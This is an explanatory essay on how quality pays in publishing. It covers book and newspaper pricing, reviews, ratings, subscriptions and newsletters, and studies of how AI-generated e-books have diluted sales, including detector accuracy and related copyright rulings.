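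An author who writes a better book therefore has to earn more by selling more copies. Suppose a novelist gets 10% of a $25 price, or $2.50 a copy, and expects to sell 4,000 copies. Another year of revision would cost her $15,000 in other earnings. To recover that through price alone, she would need another $3.75 a copy. The publisher would have to charge $62.50 without losing any readers, and no publisher would try that. At the usual price, she would need to sell 6,000 more copies, so the extra year pays only if enough people find out that the book is good.

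Shops often charge less for the most successful books than for others. When a title reaches the *New York Times* bestseller list, booksellers typically move it to the front of the store and cut its price by as much as 40%, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Surprising Impact of the Bestseller List* (2004).

Book prices haven't risen faster than inflation either. Publishing Trends' *Of Pricing and Purgatory* (2003) reports that, after inflation, hardcover fiction prices fell 2% over 25 years and hardcover non-fiction prices fell 27%. Robert Sahr, a political scientist quoted there, thought demand for books had to be sensitive to price because nobody needs to buy them. But Reimers and Waldfogel's *Digitization and Pre-Purchase Information*, which studied Amazon sales in 2018, estimated that a 10% rise in a book's price reduced its sales by only 1.7%. One reason they suggest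 is that the price is small compared with the value of the time a reader spends on the book. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said in 2013 that whenever the company studied the question, "the math tells us to raise prices".

So readers would probably pay somewhat more for individual books than sellers choose to charge. But the estimate comes from ordinary price changes, so it provides little evidence of how a $62.50 novel would sell.

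### Paying to read it sooner

Book prices differ most between hardbacks and paperbacks. In *Book value* (2002), the economist Sofronis Clerides used detailed records of American books and found that production costs differed too little to explain the price gap. A version's release date strongly affected its sales, which suggests that hardback buyers pay the higher price mainly to read the book early.

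Suppose an eager reader values a new novel at $30 in hardback now and $16 in paperback a year from now, while a patient reader values them at $16 and $14. If the hardback costs $25 and the paperback $12, the eager reader gains $5 from buying the hardback and $4 from waiting, so she buys the hardback. The patient reader waits for the paperback. If both versions instead came out on the same day, and the eager reader valued the paperback at $28, she would pay only $2 more for the hardback's sturdier binding, so the other $11 of the $13 price gap depended on making her wait.

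None of that $13 gap is a premium for better writing, because the two versions contain the same words. Good writing can still help a publisher charge the extra $13, by making more readers unwilling to wait a year for the paperback. A novelist with impatient fans will sell more hardbacks, which earn a higher royalty per copy than paperbacks. But a dull novel costs about as much in hardback as a brilliant one. Clerides found that prices varied with the cost of production and not with the strength of demand, and that they changed little over time.

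Some of the buyers paying hardback prices are libraries rather than individual readers. In *Product Selection as Price Discrimination in the Market for Books*, Clerides argues that publishers' pricing makes more sense if the market consists of two groups, libraries and individuals, who value a book's content, timing and physical quality very differently.

### Reviews and star ratings

If quality pays by increasing the number of copies sold, it matters how readers find out about it. Reimers and Waldfogel followed the daily Amazon sales ranks of 10,641 titles in the United States, Canada and Britain during 2018. Amazon doesn't publish sales, so they estimated copies sold from the ranks, using market-wide figures for bestselling books.

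The researchers measured the effect of a professional review by looking for a jump in sales on the day it appeared. A *New York Times* review raised a book's sales by 55% over the next five days, or by about 80% if the *Times* later put the book on its list of recommendations. The effect was mostly gone after two weeks, and over the year a review added just 2.8% to sales. Other newspapers' reviews had much smaller effects.

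Reviews that didn't lead to a recommendation had about two thirds of the effect of those that did, so most of the gain seems to come from appearing in the newspaper at all, and a smaller part from being praised there. However, the newspaper reportedly reviews only about 1% of the books it receives, so any review implies that an editor thought the book worth the space.

A 10% higher Amazon rating, such as 4.4 stars instead of 4.0, raised a book's sales by about 6%, according to a comparison across countries. Comparing countries was necessary because a good book can attract high ratings and high sales without one causing the other. If a book's rating rises in Canada but not in Britain, and its Canadian sales then rise relative to its British ones, the rating is a likely cause.

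The middle half of books in the study had ratings between 4.1 and 4.7 stars, and moving from the bottom of that range to the top would raise sales by about 9%. That is much smaller than the seventy-fold differences in sales among hardcover novels. But the estimate includes only the effect of the displayed rating, and leaves out the sales a book gains when readers who love it recommend it to their friends.

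Star ratings come closer than reviews to rewarding quality, at least if quality means satisfying readers. According to the American Economic Association, reviews introduce people to new books, while shoppers see star ratings only after reaching a book's page. Star ratings also help unknown authors least. They had essentially no effect on sales of the books with the fewest ratings, presumably because shoppers don't trust an average of three or four opinions. An excellent first novel with five stars can therefore gain nothing from them until a few dozen people have bought it.

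Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that star ratings benefit American readers by $35.8 million a year and professional reviews by $3.2 million. Star ratings have the larger effect because nearly every book has them, while very few books are professionally reviewed. Almost all of the benefit came from people buying better books in place of worse ones. They hardly bought more books overall, so the better books gained sales largely at the expense of other books.

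Their evidence that critics direct people to books they enjoy is weaker. Amazon users who had rated at least one professionally reviewed book gave such books 4.34 stars on average and gave books that critics had ignored 4.30. These users were harder to please than others, who gave the ignored books 4.50. The 0.04-star difference is consistent with critics knowing a little about their readers' tastes, but not much more.

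### Bad reviews, bestseller lists and prizes

Berger and colleagues separated praise from publicity more directly. To determine whether each *New York Times* review was positive or negative, they used a program to pick out sentences likely to contain opinions, shuffled them, and scored each one on its own. They classified a review as negative if fewer than half of these sentences were positive. They then compared sales in the week after the review with the previous sales trend.

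Good reviews raised sales by between 32% and 52%, whoever the author was. Bad reviews lowered sales by 15% for authors who had already published ten or more books. But for authors with at most one earlier book, a bad review raised sales by 45%, about as much as a good one.

For a new author, the critic's opinion made no detectable difference. Hardly anyone had heard of the book, and readers learned from the review that it existed. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Sorensen as saying that companies worry either about whether the public thinks well of a product or about whether people know of it at all, and that in crowded markets awareness is often the greater worry. Readers of established authors already know about the new novel, so they mainly learn from a review whether it is any good.

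The scoring was crude, which may have hidden some of the difference between good and bad reviews. A typical review had only six opinionated sentences, and when an assistant graded 100 of the reviews herself, her grades had a correlation of just 0.44 with the program's. Still, the scores showed a clear difference for established authors. The sums are also small. The median book sold 368 copies a week, so a 45% rise meant about 166 extra copies and, at a 10% royalty, a little over $400 for the author in the first week.

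It is hard to measure how a bestseller list affects a book's sales, because a book gets onto the list by selling well. To get around this, Sorensen (2006), in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, used the delay between a week's sales and the list's publication, along with the list's mistakes. Slate reports that he found 109 hardcover works of fiction missing from the *New York Times* list in 2001 and 2002. Those books show how strong sellers do without the publicity of being listed.

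Being on the list raised sales modestly for the average book and much more for first-time authors. According to Stanford's account, most buyers seemed to treat the list as a guide to what was worth reading, using other people's purchases as information, as in Music Lab. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from this, since a listed book also gets a better position in the shop and often a discount. The list ranks books by copies sold, so it can reward only the kind of quality that has already attracted buyers.

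In Kovács and Sharkey's 2014 study, books that won prizes gained readers, but their ratings fell. The winners and the shortlisted books had all impressed a jury, so they probably differed little in quality, and the winners' extra readers came mainly from the publicity. The lower rating would reduce a book's Amazon sales only slightly. By Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate, a fall from 4.0 to 3.9 stars would reduce sales by about 1.6%.

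An author can therefore profit from attention even when it brings her the wrong readers. A prize, like a newspaper review, lets a few people who have read the book carefully direct the attention of many who haven't. If juries and editors choose well, some of the money goes to better books, but the sales figures can't show whether they choose well.

### Why big cities have better newspapers

A newspaper, like a book, costs a lot to produce and very little to copy, so higher quality pays off mainly by selling more copies. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel tested an implication of this in *Product Quality and Market Size* (2010) by comparing newspapers with restaurants across American cities.

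Suppose a reporter costs $80,000 a year, and her work persuades one household in every 200 to subscribe to the paper. Each new subscriber brings in $100 a year after printing and delivery costs. In a city of 100,000 households, she attracts 500 subscribers worth $50,000 a year, so the paper loses money by hiring her. In a city of a million households, she attracts 5,000 subscribers worth $500,000 a year. The bigger city gets the better newspaper even if its residents care no more about news and pay the same price.

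Restaurants differ from newspapers because better ingredients add to the cost of every meal. A small restaurant can be as good as a large one if its customers pay enough per plate. Berry and Waldfogel found that larger cities had a wider range of restaurants, from cheap to very good, whereas their newspapers were better on average but not much more varied. A weak newspaper can't easily survive beside a strong one by charging less, because the strong one can also supply another copy for very little.

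"Product Quality and Market Size" compares newspapers with restaurants. Its measures of newspaper quality include the size of the paper and its staff, which aren't the same as accuracy or good prose. But the comparison helps explain why some kinds of writing earn a price premium and others don't. Commissioned work resembles a restaurant meal, since a client who wants a better report has to pay for more of somebody's time. A novel or a newspaper needs many buyers to cover the cost of making it better.

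### Newsroom spending and circulation

Several studies have found that newspapers' quality and commercial success go together. Logan and Sutter (2004) found that American newspapers with Pulitzer Prizes had higher circulations, even after accounting for the characteristics of their cities. Chen, Thorson and Lacy (2005) found that small and medium-sized papers that invested more in their newsrooms also had higher revenues and profits.

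Newspapers that sell well can afford more reporters, so a link between newsroom spending and sales doesn't prove that quality sells. In early 2026, for example, subscription revenue at The New York Times Company (2026) was 11.3% higher than a year before, and the cost of producing its products was up 8.5%, mainly because it spent more on journalists' pay. A reader can't tell from those two numbers alone whether better journalism brought in the subscribers or the subscribers paid for the journalism. A growing city could also raise both a newspaper's revenue and its spending on journalists. Knowing which rose first doesn't settle the question, because a publisher who expects to grow may hire in advance.

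A better test would use newsroom cuts that had nothing to do with readers. If a chain closed part of its newsrooms to pay off debts from an unrelated business, a researcher could compare subscriptions at those papers with subscriptions at similar papers that kept their staff. Random assignment also solves the problem. Chopra and colleagues ran an experiment that offered fact-checking on a newsletter, and they found almost no gain in sign-ups on average. But the newsletter was free, and fact-checking was only one feature of it. Readers might notice losing half a newsroom more than they noticed gaining a fact-checker.

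Readers may also be slow to notice a drop in quality. A paper that dismisses its investigative reporters will look much the same the next morning, and a subscriber who pays automatically may take a year or two to realize that something is missing. Until then, the cut looks profitable. The cheating seller Shapiro describes profits in the same way, by charging for high quality until buyers find out that it has fallen.

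### How fast a scoop is copied

Even when original reporting attracts readers, they may read it somewhere else. For *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2020), Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud gathered everything that French news outlets published online in 2013. They used software to group articles about the same event, find which outlet had the story first, and mark the passages that others had copied. A quarter of stories appeared on another outlet's site within four minutes.

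An earlier version of the paper, from 2017, estimated that 32.6% of the content was original and that it received 57.8% of the audience. For the same amount of text, original content had nearly three times as many readers as copied content. The researchers didn't have reader counts for each article, so they estimated them from each site's daily traffic and each article's Facebook shares.

Readers thus rewarded originality, probably in part because they had learned which outlets tend to have the news first. But the reward may not have been large enough to cover the cost of original reporting. For example, if an investigation costs €10,000 and advertising to everyone who reads about it brings in €15,000, an outlet that kept the whole audience would make €5,000. If it kept 58%, it would take in €8,700 and lose €1,300, while outlets that spent a few minutes copying the story would share the other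 €6,300.

A paywall can protect an outlet's wording, but it can't stop competitors from reporting the facts. In the 2013 data, people did the copying. An AI summary can draw on ten outlets at once and leave readers with no reason to visit any of them, so the originator's share is probably lower now than it was then.

### Subscriptions to the *New York Times*

Some publishers collect large sums from readers, most clearly the *New York Times*. *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026) reports that the paper had 13.76 million subscribers at the end of September 2026, 13.22 million of them digital-only. Digital subscriptions brought in $421.3 million of its $768.5 million total revenue over three months, according to *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026).

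That was 14.6% more digital subscription revenue than a year before. The number of digital subscribers had grown by about 12%, so the average payment rose by less than 2%, which is probably less than inflation. Most of the gain came from growth in subscribers, as it did at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* after its quiz.

Many of these people are not paying for news, or not only for news. The New York Times Company's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives a breakdown for the third quarter of 2025. The last column below is calculated from the numbers of subscribers and their average payments.

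| What subscribers had | Subscribers | Change in a year | Average payment per four weeks | Share of digital subscription revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bundle, or several products | 6.27 million | +22% | $12.84 | 70% |
| News only | 1.56 million | −26% | $12.67 | 18% |
| One other product | 3.92 million | +21% | $3.51 | 12% |

The other products are games, recipes, audio, the shopping guide Wirecutter and the sports site The Athletic. A third of digital subscribers had just one of these and no subscription to the newspaper itself. Because they paid so little, they supplied only about an eighth of the money. (Some of that did pay for journalism, since The Athletic employs reporters.)

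We can't tell from these figures how much of the bundle's revenue comes from its games. Bundle subscribers paid on average only 17 cents more than people who had news alone, but that gap may understate what the puzzles and recipes are worth. The averages mix full prices with introductory offers, and the company has reason to make the bundle look like a bargain. Extras can also earn money without raising the price, if someone who has stopped reading the news keeps paying to do the crossword.

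The fall in news-only subscriptions is just as ambiguous. The average news-only payment rose 10% in the same year, from $11.48 to $12.67, which may have driven some readers away, but many others probably switched to the bundle. Retention figures for each product could settle some of this, but Subscription Insider's *NY Times Adds 280,000 Digital-Only Subscribers as Gains Slow* notes that the company publishes neither those nor the number of subscribers still on introductory prices.

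AI agents might make it harder to limit those introductory prices to new customers. Owen reports that an investor asked whether subscribers would start using such agents to haggle over their subscriptions. The chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, said the company had seen no effect so far and could block such tools.

Few other newspapers are close to this size. The *New York Times* now has 46 times as many digital subscribers as the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had in 2024, or about 30 times as many if a third of the *Times*'s subscribers still don't take the newspaper itself. The *Times* can sell to English speakers everywhere, and Berry and Waldfogel's argument about cities applies to the internet too. A publisher with 13 million subscribers can spread the cost of a foreign bureau or a new game over all of them, at a few cents each. Even if a local paper's only court reporter is very good,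 the paper has to recover the cost of employing her from a few thousand people.

### Paid newsletters

Newsletter writers keep a larger share of what readers pay than writers in any other form of publishing. Substack, the best-known newsletter platform, takes 10% of subscription payments, and the writer gets the rest, minus card fees. A writer with 1,000 subscribers at $5 a month would take in $60,000 a year and keep about $54,000 before those fees. To earn that from a 10% royalty on a $25 hardback, she would need to sell 21,600 copies.

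Substack announced that it had passed one million paid subscriptions in November 2021 and five million in March 2025. Newsletter prices are also fairly uniform, usually starting at $5 a month, so here too a writer's income depends mainly on how many people subscribe.

A few newsletters earn a disproportionate share of the subscription money. In late 2021 Substack said that its ten highest-earning publications together earned more than $20 million a year. If the average subscriber then paid $80 a year, those ten received about a quarter of all the money. Many of the most successful writers had already made their names at newspapers, magazines or universities, and brought readers with them. An unknown writer of equal skill can start a newsletter in an afternoon, but she begins with no subscribers and without even the publicity that a novelist gets from a bad review in the *New York Times*.

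## Book sales since generated text arrived

An unknown novelist starting out today competes with far more new books than she would have a few years ago. Reimers and Waldfogel searched Amazon for English-language e-books in each of its 30 categories and recorded the number of results for each month. Releases held steady at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025.

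Amazon said its own figures didn't show that much growth but wouldn't share them, according to FlowingData (2026). Official records are inconclusive because many self-published authors neither register a copyright nor obtain an ISBN, the standard identifying number for books. US copyright registrations barely changed between 2020 and 2024, and the number of new ISBNs fell in 2024. But self-published titles with an ISBN rose 38.7% in 2025, according to trade figures cited in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*.

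Growth in releases varied widely by genre. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, travel releases rose 9.1-fold, self-help 5.3-fold and romance 3.1-fold, but literature and fiction rose only 1.3-fold.

Many of the new titles have almost no readers. In eight subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel collected in full, the tenth most prolific author in a given year used to publish about 20 books. In 2025, the author at that rank published more than 100. One author had 456 titles in the data, with 37 ratings in total.

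### Why the hundredth-best book can improve while the average falls

In Reimers and Waldfogel's model, nobody knows how good a book will be until it is out, so each new book's quality is treated as a random draw from a bell curve. When writing becomes cheaper, the number of draws rises. If the extra books are weaker, average quality falls. But the hundredth-best book may still be better than before, because more draws mean more chances of a good book.

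Suppose 10,000 books come out in a month, with quality measured in standard deviations from the average. The hundredth-best book is at the top 1% mark, which is 2.33 above average. If releases then triple and average quality falls by 0.35, the hundredth-best of the 30,000 books is at the top 0.33% mark, which is 2.71 above the new average, or 2.36 above the old one.

| Position among the month's releases | Quality with 10,000 books | Quality with 30,000 weaker books |
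| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 3.09 | 3.05 |
| 100th | 2.33 | 2.36 |
| 1,000th | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Average book | 0.00 | −0.35 |

The improvement is greatest well down the list. It is small near the top, because a bell curve thins out so fast there that even tripling the number of draws adds little.

The tenth-best book gets slightly worse in this example because every new book is assumed to be weaker, including those by people who don't use AI. If those people keep writing as they did before and the weaker books are added to theirs, the book at any given rank can't get worse.

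### Ratings as a measure of readership

Reimers and Waldfogel use the number of people who have rated a book as a stand-in for its sales. In older data with estimated sales, the correlation between the logarithms of the number of raters and estimated sales was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months.

Older books have had more time to collect ratings. To correct for this, the researchers recorded each book's ratings on 6 February and 5 April 2026, calculated how quickly ratings grow at each age, and projected every book's total to six years after release. For example, if one-year-old books typically have a third of the ratings they will have at six years, a one-year-old book with 10 ratings counts as having 30. A book with no ratings gets a small expected number, based on how often books of its age received their first ratings between the two dates.

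They applied this measure to a random sample of 331,360 books. Ratings per book were stable until 2022 and then fell, most of all in the categories that grew fastest. If a category's releases doubled relative to other categories, a typical new book in it received about 35% fewer ratings. Yet books at a given position on the list received more ratings than before, except the top 200 in each category and month, which showed no clear change. The model predicts this pattern.

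Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Amazon, was not convinced by the January 2026 version of the paper. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, Fradkin objected that websites keep changing how they ask for ratings, so the number of ratings per sale varies. A surge of interest in a category could also raise its ratings without any change in the books. Fradkin wanted someone to run an AI detector on the books, and the May revision includes that test.

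### What an AI detector found

Reimers and Waldfogel ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books and counted a book as an AI book if Pangram flagged any part of its preview. Only about 5% of previews mixed human and AI text, so few cases were ambiguous. Almost no releases before 2023 were AI books, but 53% of releases in 2025 were, and the share peaked at more than 60% during that year.

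AI books received 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, and their average score was 0.2 stars lower. They also had worse sales ranks, which answers part of Fradkin's objection because a sales rank doesn't depend on whether buyers leave ratings.

Much of the gap comes from who uses AI. In the subcategories where the researchers could follow authors from book to book, more than 40% of books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before 2023. Among the established authors, the less successful used it more. AI books in these subcategories received 78% fewer ratings than other books in 2025, but when the same author published both kinds, the AI books received only 29% fewer (95% interval, 8% to 45%). Even that difference may not come from the text, because authors might use AI mainly for books they care less about.

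The overall gap in these subcategories narrowed from 89% in 2023 to 78% in 2025. More of the narrowing seems to have come from better authors starting to use AI than from better technology. Reimers and Waldfogel think the technology improved, but the gap between books by the same author shrank only from 35% to 29%, which could easily be chance.

### How much readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel used a nested logit model, a standard way to calculate consumer surplus from people's choices, to estimate what AI books were worth to readers. They compared the surplus from all of a year's new books with the surplus from only those that had no detected AI text. The last column below is calculated from their results.

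| Year | New e-books | AI books' share of releases | Gain in consumer surplus | AI books' share of ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 3.3% | 6% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 7.2% | 12% |

The gain depends on what the readers of AI books would have done without them. A number σ between 0 and 1 describes how easily one book replaces another. If AI books receive a share *a* of all ratings, the gain is approximately

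(1 − *a*)^−(1 − σ) − 1

If σ = 1, AI books only replace other books that readers would have liked just as much, so the gain is zero. Reimers and Waldfogel used σ = 0.443, from their earlier study of Amazon sales. At that value, a gain of 7.2% means that AI books received about 12% of the ratings, though they made up more than half of the year's new books.

The same formula implies that other new books lose readers, because some people who read AI books would otherwise have chosen them. The loss is 1 − (1 − *a*)^σ, or about 5% in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel don't report this figure, and its accuracy depends on the model. If books are closer substitutes, with σ = 0.75, readers gain only 3.2% and other new books lose about 9% of their readers.

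In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel had projected a much larger gain, of a quarter to a half. They hadn't yet run a detector, so they compared all books from 2023–2025 with all books from 2020–2022, and imagined a steady state in which authors had produced every existing book under the newer conditions:

| Number of books, compared with 2020–2022 | Change in consumer surplus |
| --- | --- |
| The same | −13% |
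| The actual increase, from 3.6 to 6.7 million | +21% |
| Double | +24% |
| Triple | +53% |

The "quarter to a half" figure comes from the last two rows. The researchers drew the extra books at random from everything published in 2023–2025. Later detector results suggest that about 60% of those books had no AI text, so tripling the total also added 80% more books written without AI, including more of the popular ones. The actual number of books written without AI changed little. The May estimate is smaller mainly because it attributes to AI only the books in which Pangram found AI text.

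Estimates differ even for the January scenarios. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gives a gain of roughly 5% for the actual increase and 10% for a tripling. In the abstract of their latest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel give no percentage and say that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly". The 7% is therefore a rough estimate, though a gain of 50% now looks very unlikely.

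### Actual sales of genre novels

Ratings don't measure what a book earned. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Xinyue Liu, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon obtained daily Amazon sales data from one of the five largest American publishers, which tracks about 500,000 titles. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, about 60% of it romance. They left out books that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, since such books hardly sell. That left 14,419 novels with usable data.

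The researchers got the complete text of each novel from its author, a library or a shop, and ran all of it through Pangram. They then compared sales from the first advance orders until 90 days after release:

| Share of the text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
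| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20.0% of titles, 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue. Novels with no AI text made up 62.9% of titles, 71.7% of copies and 72.5% of revenue. The AI-heavy novels therefore sold about half as many copies per title (0.61 times the average, compared with 1.14) and earned about 8% less revenue per copy (0.93 times the average, compared with 1.01).

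AI-heavy novels earned about half as much per title as novels without AI text, almost entirely because they sold fewer copies. This is to be expected when most books in a format cost about the same. The 8% price difference isn't necessarily a quality premium, because self-published authors set their own prices and beginners may choose low ones to attract their first readers.

Novels with more AI text sold fewer copies. Those with over 10% AI text sold 65% as many copies as the average title, and those with over 50% sold 53% as many. AI-heavy novels were also less common among the top-selling 5% of books, making up 10% of that group.

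But the 12.1% is an average over the whole period. AI-heavy novels rose from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning one sold 80,431 copies in a year for $643,000, before Amazon's commission, and another author's eight AI-heavy titles brought in $1.7 million.

None of the 14,419 novels disclosed whether it contained AI text, and Amazon doesn't show customers what authors tell it about their use of AI. The AI-heavy novels therefore probably sold poorly for reasons other than an AI label, such as weaker writing, worse covers or less experienced authors. People in label experiments rate a text lower when they think AI wrote it, so disclosure might have reduced these sales further.

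### Falling revenue per book

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of sampled novels that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while their combined revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling title fell by 54% because each title sold fewer copies on average. Total copies sold grew 7.3-fold, so revenue per copy rose by about 22%.

The comparison exaggerates dilution because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. In the first quarter every book is new, but three years later most are past their peak sales.

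Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. Total revenue rises from $100,000 for 100 titles in the first quarter to $340,000 for 1,300 titles in the thirteenth. Revenue per title drops from $1,000 to $262, even though readers treat each new book exactly as before. The real catalogue grew 38.3-fold, much more than the 13-fold growth that steady releases would produce, but some of the fall in revenue per title must still come from ageing.

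Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in a separate comparison that counts only launch revenue, up to 90 days after each book's release. Average launch revenue rose for books released in 2024, then fell below its 2023 level for those released in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, it fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight for novels without any AI text. The addition of poorly selling AI books therefore doesn't fully explain the decline.

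The fall may have been larger than it looks. The 2023 books had more time to reach the top 1.5 million, so the sample probably includes more books from that year that started badly.

Fantasy and horror were the exception, with revenue per novel without AI text rising by 35%. AI text reached this genre later than any other and remained least common there, so the researchers take the rise as evidence against a general slump in the market. But a boom in demand for fantasy would also have raised revenue, and eight genres are too few to rule that out.

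They also report that novels without AI text held 88% of the top 25 positions in the genres and months with the least AI text, and about 63% in those with the most. Some of that difference is arithmetic, because AI-heavy books will take more of the top positions if they make up a larger share of the catalogue, even when each is as likely as before to succeed. Novels without AI text may also lose top positions without losing income if a genre's total sales are growing.

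### Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited is an Amazon subscription that gives readers access to a large catalogue of e-books for $12 a month. About half of the books in Reimers and Waldfogel's January sample were in it. A subscriber pays nothing extra to start another novel, so if it disappoints her, she loses only the time she spent on it. She therefore has less reason than a buyer to stick to authors she knows.

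A fixed fee also limits the money writers can share. If a subscriber reads ten novels a month and two of them are now AI-heavy, other writers have lost a fifth of her reading, although she pays Amazon the same $12.

The sales lead of novels without AI text over AI-heavy ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. This fits the explanation, but the comparison involves only a few genres, which differ in other ways. The publisher's data also doesn't distinguish borrowed books from bought ones. The researchers calculated revenue by multiplying units by price, so the figure would overstate what readers spent if some units were borrowed.

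### Different shares of AI books

Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in 53% of new books, while Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues found that only 20% of novels were AI-heavy. The figures measure different things:

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books | all categories | self-published genre fiction |
| Unsold books | included | mostly excluded |
| Text checked | 1,000-word preview | whole book |
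| Counts as AI | any flagged text | over 25% flagged |
| Period of the figure | 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 |

The two estimates are much closer when they cover similar periods and use similar definitions. For 2023–2025 as a whole, about 40% of Reimers and Waldfogel's books contained AI text, as did 37% of the novels. The match is partly luck, because checking whole novels raises the second figure by catching AI text that a preview would miss, while leaving out non-fiction and unsold books lowers it.

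The two studies also imply similar sales gaps. AI books received 61% fewer ratings in one study, and AI-heavy novels sold 47% fewer copies in the other. In the January version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that a book with ten times as many ratings had sold only about 4.6 times as many copies. By that estimate, 61% fewer ratings means about 47% fewer copies.

The studies are harder to reconcile on books without AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel found that readership of these books stayed roughly level, and that authors who had published before language models released more books after 2023. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues found that revenue from books without AI text fell. Both could be right if dilution is confined to genre fiction or to the first 90 days after release. Average revenue also depends heavily on a few bestsellers, while Reimers and Waldfogel's logarithmic measure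 mostly reflects the typical book.

### Could detector errors explain the results?

Pangram can mistake human writing for AI text, but it found almost no AI text in nearly 10,000 books from 2020 to 2022, when few authors could have used a language model. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* and found that only Pangram could keep the rate of such mistakes below 0.5% without becoming less accurate.

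Small error rates matter more for whole novels, because the detector checks each one in many pieces and a single flagged piece moves a book out of the "no AI text" group. Pangram's developers report that the detector wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts. If that rate applied to each of 200 pieces, about 8% of entirely human novels would have at least one piece wrongly flagged. Such errors could make some human novels look as if they contain a little AI text, but they can't explain the AI-heavy group, because practically no human novel would have 25% of its pieces flagged.

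Other detectors can be much less stable. The Week's *When bots write books* describes how Originality.ai gave a confidence score of 100% that Antonio Bricio, an aspiring author, had used AI in a science-fiction manuscript. After Bricio deleted a few sentences, it gave a score of 100% that he had not.

Undetected AI text is a more serious problem for the dilution result. Pangram missed nearly all of the fine-tuned prose in the blind comparison with trained writers. If authors increasingly use fine-tuned models or disguise their text, some novels in the "no AI text" group are AI-generated. If those novels sell badly, the group's average revenue would fall even if human authors earned as much as before.

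A book might also be wrongly counted as AI-heavy if its author wrote every scene herself and then had a language model polish her sentences. Jabarian and Imas note that uses of AI such as correcting grammar may be hard to distinguish from other uses.

Even perfect detection of AI text wouldn't show that AI books caused the fall in revenue. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues describe their results as associations. The authors without AI text in 2025 aren't the same people as those in 2023, and if more beginners started publishing, that by itself would lower average revenue. A better test would follow the same authors over time and compare genres that have a lot of AI text with genres that have little.

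### *Shy Girl* and a bestselling biography

In March 2026 Hachette, a major publisher, cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. Hachette had accepted the book, so its editors hadn't seen its suspected origin as a reason to turn it down. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, observes that publishers and awards that ban AI text are also unlikely to use software to look for it. They may therefore give money and attention to work they prohibit.

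Hachette had judged the novel good enough to publish and cancelled it after new information emerged about how it was written, so the cancellation doesn't show that the novel was bad. That information makes no difference to readers who care only about the text, but those who want a human author got it late, and from an outside analysis.

Readers of another book recognised its poor quality without being told, but only after they had bought it. Pixel Envy's *Amazon Will Print Book-Length A.I. Gibberish on Demand*, quoting the *New York Times*, describes an AI-generated biography of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The book came out in February 2025, became an Amazon bestseller after Kirk was killed that September, and probably sold thousands of copies. Dozens of reviewers then called it things like "mind-numbing" and "a scam", and Amazon removed it.

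The reviews worked, but too late for the early buyers, and the seller can publish the next biography under another name.

### Dilution in court

Dilution has also become an important question in American copyright law. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for using their books without permission to train its language models. Meta argued that this was fair use, which allows some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair, including its effect on the market for the copied work.

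In fair use cases, courts usually ask whether people will buy the copy instead of the original. Judge Vince Chhabria also considered whether a model could produce so many competing books that human authors sell fewer, even if none of those books copies theirs. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, the court called this indirect substitution "highly relevant". But the authors suing Meta had offered no evidence of it, and Meta won in June 2025. Publishers Weekly reports that Chhabria thought authors with better evidence of market effects would often win such cases.

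William Alsup, another judge in the same district, had taken the opposite view two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared the complaint to objecting that teaching "schoolchildren to write well" would produce more competing books. Mass Law Blog recounts that Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because a language model lets one person mass-produce text for sale. *Training on Trial* (2026) notes that the judges also differed on whether it mattered that the companies had used pirated copies.

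Chhabria had asked whether AI-generated books compete in the same markets as human-written ones, and how that affects sales of the human-written books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, who include a copyright scholar, present their study as evidence on both questions. The evidence on the first is convincing for genre fiction, since AI-heavy novels now account for about a fifth of the sales in their sample. On the second, the study shows falling revenue but doesn't establish the cause.

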